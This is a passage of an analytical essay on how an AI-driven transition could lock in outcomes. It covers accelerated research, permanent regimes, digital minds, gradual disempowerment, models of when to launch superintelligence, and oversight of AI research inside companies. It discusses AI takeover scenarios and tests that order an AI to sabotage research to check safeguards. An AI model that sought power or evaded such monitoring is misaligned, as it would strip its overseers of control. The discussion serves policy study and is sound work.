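AI could supply far more than this if current trends continued. The amount of hardware for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running it about tenfold, so the AI workforce grows 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing, AI does not speed up its own development, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Research effort would still rise ten-million-fold in ten years, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress. (They write ten billion in one passage, but the growth rates in their table give ten million.)

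The gap between 620 and ten million leaves plenty of room for error, but research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. The table shows the equation's results for the conservative scenario under three assumptions about these physical inputs. As before, σ measures how easily thinking can replace them, and thinking has a weight of 0.7.

| Physical inputs | Progress in ten years, measured at the old pace |
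|---|---|
| Research doesn't need them | about 280 years |
| Fixed, σ = 1 | about 170 years |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | about 18 years |

The first row is a little below the published figure, but the difference between the last two rows matters much more. A century of progress in a decade is a cautious estimate if extra thinking always helps, but if thinking and laboratory work are complements, ten million times as much thinking less than doubles the pace.

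MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a less favourable model, suggested by Trammell, in which additional researchers run out of useful work sooner. In this model, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is then no longer clear.

They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI could design much better experiments, get more out of existing data and use simulations in place of some laboratory work. Companies would have a strong reason to build more laboratories and, later, robots to run them. Fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could also keep the average up even if medicine and particle physics made no progress at all.

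The point about averages is correct, but it supports the larger thesis less than it might seem to. The thesis depends on how fast particular technologies arrive, such as autonomous weapons, surveillance, robots and AI itself. A century's worth of progress in mathematics, for example, would not force anyone to decide who owns the asteroids. Several of the technologies that matter depend heavily on software, so they could arrive early even if average progress never reached a century's worth in a decade. New medicines could meanwhile arrive at close to the usual speed, and that combination would be bad for welfare.

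### Many decisions at once

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

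If technology advanced ten times as fast, a century of new technology would arrive in a decade, but people wouldn't think or learn ten times as fast. A country that votes every four years would hold two or three elections in that time instead of 25. Everyone would have a tenth of the time to deal with the same amount of new technology, so history could take a different course than it would if everything sped up equally.

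Governments correct many of their mistakes by trying a policy, seeing how it works and changing it, which takes years. During a fast transition, they might have to settle the rules for AI-run armies, property in space and the legal status of AI systems before seeing how any of those rules work. AI advisers could help a lot, but somebody would still have to understand the advice and persuade a legislature to act on it.

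### What people can't leave to superintelligence

Some researchers think alignment is the only one of these problems that really matters. On this all-or-nothing view, an unaligned superintelligence will take control permanently, and nothing else people have done will make a difference. If the superintelligence is aligned, people can ask it to solve the other problems. The view therefore implies that people should work on alignment now and leave the other problems for later.

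MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. There is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster, and most work on nanotechnology can probably wait. But they argue that work on other problems can't be put off.

Some problems will arise before superintelligence exists. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a government. A later superintelligence might be able to work out how to restore the balance of power, but the group would control it and have no reason to use it for that. New weapons and AI-generated propaganda could also do serious damage before AI is good enough to defend against them.

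Other problems arise late but have to be addressed early. Countries are discussing a major new agreement on outer space, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it by around 2027. The last major agreement has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Political leaders and chief executives also tend to serve for years, so the people who make the decisions during a fast transition may already be in office when it begins.

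The most interesting deadline concerns agreements to share power. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and one has an 80 per cent chance of winning everything while the other has 20 per cent. They could instead agree to split the benefits 80 to 20. If each country values resources by their square root, so that additional wealth is worth less and less, both would rather sign:

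| | Value of racing | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Likely winner | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Likely loser | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Winner, after the race | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Once one country has won, it would lose by sharing. The agreement is therefore possible only while both sides are uncertain who will win.

That is a good reason to negotiate early, but it doesn't show that an early agreement would hold. The last row also gives the winner a reason to break its promise, and nobody could stop a country with a decisive advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard. The calculation also assumes that governments want wealth for its own sake. A government that mostly wants to be stronger than its rival might prefer the race.

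A defender of the all-or-nothing view could reply that many of these problems need to be postponed more than solved. Before superintelligence arrives, countries would only have to agree not to start dividing the galaxy, and they could work out how to divide it later. This is a fair point, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the solar system. But countries would have to negotiate even a temporary ban before somebody launched a probe. Alignment also leaves open whose instructions the AI follows, and a ruler who likes flattery may choose an AI adviser that provides it.

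### How a decision could become permanent

*What is lock-in?* collects definitions of the term. Under a narrow one by the physicist Jess Riedel, values are locked in if a single AGI-run authority holds them, stands above all others, and never changes them. The broader sense, which covers anything that becomes very hard to change, seems more useful here because several powers could lock something in together, by treaty or by accident.

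*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the strongest claim about how long the results could last. It argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper does not predict that anyone will do this.

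Preserving the goals is the easier part, because computers can copy information exactly and check the copies against one another. Suppose each copy of a constitution has a 1 per cent chance of damage every year. A single copy would last about a hundred years on average. With 21 copies in separate places, repaired every year to match the majority, the text would be lost only if at least 11 copies were damaged in the same year. The chance of that is about 3 in 100 million billion, so the text would very probably outlast the Sun. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war or a hacker could damage many at once.

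Even a perfectly preserved text needs someone to apply it. Judges have changed what constitutions mean in practice without altering a word, partly because each generation of judges grew up in different circumstances from the last. An AI judge could stay the same for a thousand years. If its successors began to interpret the text differently, officials could restart an old copy and ask it what the founders meant.

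This requires solving the problem of oversight. A regime that wants its AI to stay loyal must first be sure of the AI's goals and then check every improved version. It could avoid those checks by never upgrading, but then its AI would fall behind any rival's. The most stable regimes would therefore be those without serious rivals.

AI could also remove the problem of succession, which has ended or transformed many regimes. Even an absolute ruler dies eventually, and the next one may want something else. If each change of ruler has a one in five chance of causing a major change in policy, a policy has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten of them. An AI that governs according to the first ruler's wishes needs no successor. Advances in medicine might also keep the ruler alive, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people may one day be able to alter their own beliefs, or their children's,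 so that those beliefs never change again.

Agreements could become permanent even without a dictator. Two countries might build their automated armies so that neither army can break a treaty between them, or have an AI that both trust enforce it. This would solve an old problem, since no court can now force a great power to keep its word, and it could make agreements to share power credible. But it could also make a foolish treaty impossible to leave, even after both sides had come to regret it. A clause that let both sides amend the treaty would help, provided they included it before the treaty became binding. A single country could also commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack, even when retaliation would only hurt it further.

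The last mechanism is claiming resources in space before anyone else. Russia expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better weapons, and it is still powerful largely because of that land. Space offers much more to claim, because Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. A country or company that claimed these resources first could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone.

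Settling other stars would be even harder to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that launching 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take at least as much energy as the Sun gives off in a fraction of a minute. Each probe would carry the information and machinery to start a new civilisation. A government that changed its mind a year after a launch could send a radio message, but the message would take about a century to catch up and would work only if the probes obeyed it. If star systems are also easier to defend than to attack, as some researchers think, the first owners might keep them indefinitely. This is the most speculative of these mechanisms because it depends on machines that nobody has built, but it is also the one for which a few years' lead could matter for longest.

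Permanence can be good. A permanent end to slavery would be a lock-in, and few people would want to reconsider it. The danger is that people would have to choose what to make permanent when they least understood the new world.

### More than survival

Avoiding extinction and AI takeover would still leave most questions about welfare open, including how people share the wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to more than double average incomes, and robots could raise them much further. But if output rose tenfold while ordinary people's share of it fell from 60 to 5 per cent, they would end up with about 17 per cent less than before.

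Wealth doesn't guarantee freedom. A government with loyal AI police could give everyone a comfortable house and excellent healthcare, and still watch every conversation and imprison anyone who organised against it. People might accept this at first and have no way out when a later ruler was less generous.

The values that guide a society matter most for those who have no say in it. Over the last century, people became much richer and also developed industrial farming, which confines vast numbers of animals in terrible conditions. Greater wealth would not end this unless people cared enough to end it. If the most powerful countries of 1800 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal. It would be surprising if people today were the first without comparable blind spots.

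### Digital minds

One possible blind spot is the treatment of digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Such systems might be able to suffer or enjoy their existence. Nobody knows how to tell whether a computer has experiences, and philosophers disagree about what would allow one to have them.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people for estimates in February and March 2025. The group consisted of 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The respondents considered only digital minds whose welfare could go up or down at least about as much as a typical person's.

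| Question | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one by 2030 | 20% |
| By 2040 | 40% |
| By 2050 | 50% |
| By 2100 | 65% |
| Digital minds will arrive before AGI | 27.5% |

Participants then had to suppose that the first digital mind appears by 2040 and uses machine learning, as today's AI does. The median participant expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people within five years of the first one, and as much as a trillion people within ten. A trillion is more than a hundred times the current human population. On these estimates, how well life goes after the transition would depend mostly on how well it goes for digital minds.

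Participants disagreed on whether that would be good or bad, but leaned slightly towards good. Developers might design digital minds to be happy, or might ignore their welfare and make them suffer during training. Most participants expected the public to underestimate how much welfare was at stake, and expected only a minority of people to support full civil rights for digital minds.

The survey deserves some caution because most participants had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the forum LessWrong, where people tend to take digital minds seriously. Caviola and Saad also call "welfare capacity" an ambiguous notion. A separate survey of 582 AI researchers gives some reassurance about the dates, since its median estimates of the chance of AI with subjective experience were 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. But neither group could test its answers, and even experts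 on consciousness would be guessing, because science hasn't answered the question.

Asking AI systems whether they have feelings won't settle the question, because their answers mostly show how companies trained them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that companies will want some products, such as AI companions, to act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do. Companies will want other systems to deny having feelings or to say that they enjoy serving people, because it is inconvenient to own something with rights.

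Misjudging whether digital minds can suffer could do enormous harm. If people ignore minds that can, they could build an economy that causes far more suffering than anything in history, and then find it too profitable to give up. Granting rights to machines that feel nothing could instead give away money and power that living beings need. Ordinary rights might not work even for a machine that certainly had feelings, because if every running copy had a vote, whoever could copy themselves fastest would win the election.

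Rights could also affect safety. An AI that can own property and refuse work may have less reason to seize power, but it would also start with more power if it tried. Oversight may require monitoring an AI and shutting it down, and both might harm it. Survey participants disagreed about whether AI safety and the welfare of digital minds would mostly help or hinder each other. The case for working on these questions before companies run billions of copies of such systems is strong, because early habits could be hard to break.

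### Aiming for a good place to choose from

If people can't yet say what the best future would be, they could try to reach a position from which they, or wiser descendants, could find out. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill calls such a position "viatopia". He compares people aiming for it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education will help.

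The idea is an alternative to two other approaches. The first, utopianism, is to choose an ideal society and try to build it, but earlier generations' ideal societies mostly look terrible to us now. The second is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this works well in normal times but gives no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive together, or to decide whether a quick gain is worth a long-term loss.

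His list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars. People would also have to keep many different futures possible, think seriously about their values, and debate in ways that let better arguments win.

The exact definition is more demanding than the list suggests. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of certainly reaching one of the best feasible futures. Suppose such a future is worth 100. A peaceful, comfortable society that will stay at 30 forever is not a viatopia, but a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching 100 and a 40 per cent chance of ending at 0 is, because its expected value is 60. Many people would prefer to live in the first society, and might reasonably ask why a 40 per cent chance of ruin counts as a good position.

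MacAskill's list also contains a tension, because a viatopia has to keep its options open but also be stable enough that nobody can overthrow it. People would have to make some things very hard to change, such as free debate and limits on power, to keep everything else open, as constitutions already try to do. A reader of the essay raised the more practical objection that people rarely agree on anything important, so there may be no "we" to choose a viatopia.

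The idea of a viatopia is still a clear improvement on the all-or-nothing view because it covers what aligned AI should be used for. Without a viatopia, aligned AI could give one ruler what he wants forever.

### Losing control without an explosion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the future gradually, rather than in the few dramatic years that the arguments so far suggest. This could happen without an intelligence explosion, a coup or an AI that plots against them. As AI takes over more roles, people lose the leverage that came from their work and taxes, and culture comes to depend less on them too.

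People could lose influence without anyone wanting that result. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that replaces them with AI, and a minister who ignores AI advice makes worse decisions than a rival who follows it. Each choice helps the person who makes it, and AI may do exactly what each user asks, but together the choices leave people with less and less influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who discuss this as "value erosion", add that competition could force the process on people even if it made them worse off.

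This is a serious objection to looking for one decisive moment, because people who wait for an intelligence explosion might watch for the wrong signs. It is a much weaker objection to the larger thesis, since a slow transition can also decide how well life goes afterwards.

Voters could try to stop the process by banning AI from some jobs, taxing it or giving everyone a share in the companies that own it. It is less clear whether they could do so late in the process, because by then their news, candidates and advice might also come from AI.

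### A series of changes

Genewein and colleagues think AGI is more likely to transform society through a series of changes, as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another, than in a single step.

Some of these changes could come even if the best AI stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest companies can afford now, such as searching a major operating system for hundreds of security flaws. The researchers compare the effect to industrialisation, but for cognitive rather than physical work.

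A series of changes could be much safer than one leap, because a country that handled the first change badly could learn from it before the next. Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they don't take for granted that it could cure ageing or restore the climate.

Whether people can learn from one change before the next depends on how far apart the changes are and whether the early ones can be reversed. If AI transforms persuasion in one year, the army in the next and industry two years later, a government might use the first change to prevent anyone from challenging its use of the others. The order of the changes would matter a lot, and an early mistake could do more damage than a late one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect many separate challenges, so the disagreement is mostly with the popular picture of a single day when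 everything changes.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people in control throughout.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Invention can be very fast while the other steps remain slow. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and changed how people worked. Hospitals, courts and power stations have even better reasons to be slow, because mistakes there can kill people or ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's work to become supervising AI.

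If they are right, the thesis fails at several points, because institutions would have time to adapt, oversight would keep working, and no one would gain enough of a lead to escape the usual checks on power.

They are probably right about large parts of the economy, and their argument usefully corrects forecasts that assume a capable model will quickly transform hospitals. But the uses that matter most for lock-in may not depend on general adoption. AI companies can use their own models for research as soon as the models are ready, as Anthropic already does with Claude, without waiting for any hospital or court to change how it works. A government that wants AI for surveillance or cyber attacks also needs far fewer people to adopt it than a company selling to the public does.

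Armies and police forces are large organisations with old equipment and rigid rules, so they may adopt AI more slowly than this suggests. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a few early adopters could gain decisive power while everyone else was still reorganising to use AI. How fast armed forces hand over important decisions to AI would be a better test of this than how many people use chatbots.

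### How long choices have lasted

History gives a more general reason to doubt that the results would last. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted 12 years. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, despite a huge army, secret police and control of every newspaper. In *The scope of longtermism* (2021), Thorstad argues that for most things people can do, the chance of a large effect on the far future falls faster than its size rises. He allows exceptions, such as looking for asteroids that could wipe out humanity, but thinks they are rare.

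MacAskill himself made a related argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). If civilisation lasts a long time, almost everyone who ever lives will live in the future. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if people alive now had more influence than any of them, so the claim that they do needs extraordinary evidence. Later generations will probably also know more about how to use their influence.

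This argument is strongest against the claim that the present is the single most important time in history. The thesis requires only that the transition be one of a few times when people could lock something in. Such times would tend to come early in history, because once something is locked in, later generations have less left to decide. Living near one would therefore be less of a coincidence, though this doesn't show that one is happening now.

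The evidence from failed regimes is harder to answer. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has only about a 1 in 150 chance of lasting 500 years. It would need an annual risk about 14,000 times lower to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in is possible because AGI could remove weaknesses that put regimes at risk of collapse, such as mortal rulers, disloyal officers and decaying records. History is weak evidence about a regime without these weaknesses, because there has never been one.

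But to last millions of years, the regime would have to eliminate every cause almost perfectly, including any that nobody has thought of, such as a flaw shared by every copy of its AI. Suppose five causes contribute equally to the 1 per cent annual risk and AI eliminates four of them. The regime would then last 500 years on average instead of 100. Lock-in for a few centuries is therefore much more plausible than lock-in for millions of years. A few centuries would be long enough to settle the welfare of everyone now alive and of many generations after them, but not of everyone who will ever live.

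## Whether to slow or steer the transition, and by what means

If the transition could settle how people live for centuries, it may be worth taking longer over it. But an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases, end poverty and protect people from other dangers, and some of those it could have helped will die during the delay.

Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, the launch has an expected value of 0.80. Waiting a year would lower the risk to 17 per cent, but it would also reduce the value of a good outcome by 1 per cent. The expected value is then 0.83 × 0.99, or about 0.82, so waiting is slightly better.

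If p is the risk today and q is the risk after the delay, waiting is better as long as the share of value it costs is below

(p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

In the example, the year is worthwhile as long as it loses less than 3.6 per cent of the value, which is more than three times the assumed loss of 1 per cent. If the loss stays at 1 per cent, the year has to lower the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. If nobody makes AI any safer during the year, the expected value falls to 0.79.

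The table extends the example to longer delays, both if safety research removes 15 per cent of the remaining risk every year and if it removes none.

| Years of delay | Remaining risk with research | Expected value with research | Expected value if idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 5% | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 2% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
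| 22 | 0.6% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The best delay in this case is about eight years. After that, another year of research reduces the risk too little to make up for the benefits lost by waiting, and a delay of 22 years is no better than not delaying. A delay without safety research never brings a net benefit, so a ban that kept safety researchers away from capable models could be worse than no ban.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

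The 1 per cent in this example is only an assumption. Economists have tried to work out what people would lose by waiting, or by never building such AI at all. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how much risk of extinction a planner acting for everyone should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.)

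They compare two worlds. In the first, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. In the second, AI does all the work and takes over the important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would hold the economy back. If the AI shares people's goals, consumption grows by 30 per cent a year. If it doesn't, everyone dies at once. The planner discounts future welfare by 3 per cent a year.

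The answer depends mostly on how much good extra wealth does for people who are already well off. The model measures welfare as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence and θ (theta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As θ approaches 1, this becomes the logarithm of C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare and there is no upper limit. When θ is 2, welfare can never rise above 1, however rich people become.

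The planner accepts a risk of extinction of up to 45 per cent when θ is 1, but only about 1 in 100,000 when θ is 2, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic.

The second number is unreliable because it depends on an unrealistic starting point. Working backwards from the published results gives current consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which is far too high for any country. People that rich have almost nothing to gain from growth when θ is 2. If current consumption is 50 times subsistence instead, the same equations give an acceptable risk of about 1 per cent, a thousand times higher. That is still well below the 10 to 25 per cent risk that several heads of AI companies have estimated, according to Growiec and Prettner, so the planner would still refuse, but by a much smaller margin.

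They also calculate that, with θ at 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5 per cent of all consumption, every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an eighth of an income that grows by 30 per cent a year overtakes the starting income in just under eight years. Starting from 50 times subsistence, the figure is 75 per cent. Actual spending is tiny by comparison. They cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions on making AI more capable.

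The model leaves out two things that could change the result. It has no case in which people stay in control and still get much faster growth, which is what most supporters of AI hope for. It also assumes that AI makes people richer without helping them live longer. Growiec and Prettner accept that lower mortality would make the gamble more attractive, and a richer person may value another fifty years of life far more than another doubling of income.

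### If only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on those extra years. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will, and about 170,000 people already die every day. His calculations count only people alive now, leaving out future generations and digital minds. He says the results don't by themselves imply any particular policy.

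The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. In that case, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

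Nobody has to choose between now and never, though. Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as some of the best delays:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
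| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little when research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The longest delays come when the pace of research is between these extremes, or when the risk starts very high.

In this model, the best moment to launch comes when

k × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

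Here p is the current risk, k is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence and m₁ is the death rate after it. The left side is what people gain by waiting a little longer, and the right side is roughly their chance of dying in the meantime. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the two sides are equal when the risk is about 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent falls to that level in eight months.

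The result depends heavily on the death rate, m₀. Bostrom uses 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, which produces the right life expectancy but far too many deaths in the near future. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are still a long way from old age. With this lower rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, which takes about eleven years instead of eight months. The true figure is a little lower, because people now alive get older while they wait. Even someone who cares only about the present population therefore has a better case for patience than the published table suggests.

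Counting future generations strengthens that case. If civilisation could last for a million years, losing one year of its best period hardly matters, while extinction would lose nearly everything. The main cost of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation first. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate by Ord from 2020 that puts extinction from all causes by 2100 at about one in six, with ten percentage points of that from AI. The rest comes to just under 0.1 per cent a year. Using this in place of the death rate gives a third answer to the same question:

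| Who counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| People now alive, with the actual death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.09% | 0.8% | 30 years |

All three rows start with a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be right if all future people count. But nearly two billion people would die during a thirty-year delay, and many of them might otherwise have lived for centuries. A better forecast of AI progress wouldn't settle how to weigh their lives against those of people who don't exist yet.

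People alive today also have different interests. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier date. The young and healthy can wait longer. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Self-interest therefore supports speed only for someone who thinks the danger is low enough, or is falling too slowly to justify waiting.

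### Fast to AGI, then a pause

A delay might also be worth more at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. His resulting strategy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to AGI and then be ready to slow down.

In one of his scenarios, AGI would normally arrive in ten years. Once it exists, safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best plan is to build AGI as early as possible and then wait 1.3 years before releasing it widely, when the risk is still about 10 per cent.

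This is a good argument for saving some of the delay until researchers have something worth studying, but a weaker one for hurrying until then. A company that has just built AGI could use it to automate its own research, and its rivals may be only months behind, so the pause has to hold just when the incentive to break it is strongest. Bostrom also assumes that safety progress will come in a burst, but people may learn much less from AGI's research than he hopes if they can't judge it.

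Speeding up safety research helps in all these models. In Bostrom's simple model, if safety research removed 50 per cent of the risk each year instead of 10, the wait would be 2.6 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 3 per cent instead of 19. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments use tax incentives, prizes, computing time and promises to buy the results to support safety research and beneficial uses of AI, such as the search for treatments for neglected diseases. Such measures steer the transition without slowing it, so they avoid most of the objections to a pause. But they also depend on knowing whether safety research is getting faster.

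### Seeing what happens inside the companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements for this purpose. It recommends that companies compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research, for example through staff surveys. It also recommends tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it, because AI leaves far more detailed records than people do and companies can monitor it continuously, which no employee would accept.

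Some of the measurements are easy to make. A company already knows how many researchers it employs, how it divides its computing hardware between uses, and how much of its research budget goes to hardware instead of salaries. It can also list what its AI systems may do without permission. Counting the AI mistakes that got past human reviewers takes more work, because someone has to go back and look for them.

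No single number is enough, because a rise in high-stakes decisions involving AI may be harmless on its own but gives a company good reason to worry if it also finds more defects in AI's work. Companies won't want to publish all of these numbers, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reporting them confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals.

Reporting fails if nobody has decided what to do with the results. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on productivity, on how much their researchers use AI and on how often people have to step in. But as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out, neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits. A company could base one trigger on a test in which it orders an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether the company's normal safeguards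 detect it. The company might agree in advance to stop expanding automated research if the safeguards caught fewer than, say, 95 per cent of these attempts. It would still have to assume that real sabotage resembles the sabotage in the test.

### The gap in the law

Most laws on advanced AI were written with products in mind, but automated research can happen entirely inside a company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined three sets of rules and one American bill as they stood in January 2026:

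| Rules | Coverage of AI used only inside a company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covered, unless the AI is solely for scientific research | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | "Extensive" use triggers duties, but the law doesn't define it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered | The same undefined term, and no protection for whistleblowers |
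| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | No enforcement until the company releases the system | Regulators can demand data only if they already know whom to investigate |

The AI models a company uses internally can be more dangerous than the versions it sells. Staff often use models that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. These models may also be able to change the company's code or start new training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

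Internal systems also change more often than released products. A regulator can ask for an assessment when a product is released, but a company can adjust an internal system every day. California and New York require summaries of internal use every quarter. If research went ten times as fast as today, each summary would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the 15 days California allows for reporting a serious incident would cover five months of it.

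The hardest gap to close is that regulators depend on the companies for nearly everything they know. Customers, journalists and rivals can test a model only once it is released. Kwon and Casper contrast this dependence with nuclear power, where American government inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still found that reporting laws either didn't properly cover AI research inside companies or didn't specify what companies had to report.

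### Inspectors and safety cases

The nuclear example suggests one remedy. Chan and colleagues propose that outside evaluators test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or work permanently inside the company to audit or supervise its research. American bank examiners are another precedent.

An evaluator embedded in an AI company can notice things that no report would mention, such as a safety test that managers quietly dropped. To do this, evaluators need access to unreleased models, their own computing budget, enough expertise to understand the work and someone to tell about what they find. If the company chooses them, pays them and can make them sign a nondisclosure agreement, they will find it hard to be much more critical than its own safety team. Evaluators who stay for years may also adopt the company's views, and rotating them would help only if there were enough qualified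 people.

Inspectors, like the company's own reviewers, would have far too much automated research to check by hand. They would need AI to help them, preferably built by a different developer so that it doesn't share all the blind spots of the AI it inspects.

A safety case puts more of the burden on the company. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If companies had to make one before each large training run, they would have to explain what could go wrong while it was still easy to stop. Engineers in older industries make such arguments about systems whose failures they understand fairly well. With AI, the evidence often comes from tests, which may reveal little. Bostrom assumes in his model that a system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe fails each test 20 per cent of the time. It therefore has a 51 per cent chance of passing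 three tests in a row, while a system with half the risk has a 73 per cent chance, so three passes are only weak evidence that a system is the safer of the two.

The rule also needs a definition of a large training run. Suppose it applies to runs above a fixed amount of compute, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After three years, a company could match a model trained at the limit with a twenty-seventh of the compute, and the rule would not apply. If research went ten times as fast, that would take less than four months. Companies can also improve a finished model without another large run. So whether the rule applies should depend at least partly on what a system can do and what the company lets it do.

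Safety cases are still worth having, mainly because they require a reviewer who can reject them. A company that must convince a sceptical outsider has to prepare for awkward questions that it could otherwise skip when a rival is close behind.

### Limits on speed

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could limit how much AI's capabilities increase within a given period. This would give people time to study each generation of models before the next one arrived. A single year-long pause followed by a rapid catch-up would give them a year to study today's models but hardly any time with the dangerous ones. Spreading that year over ten generations would give them more than an extra month with each.

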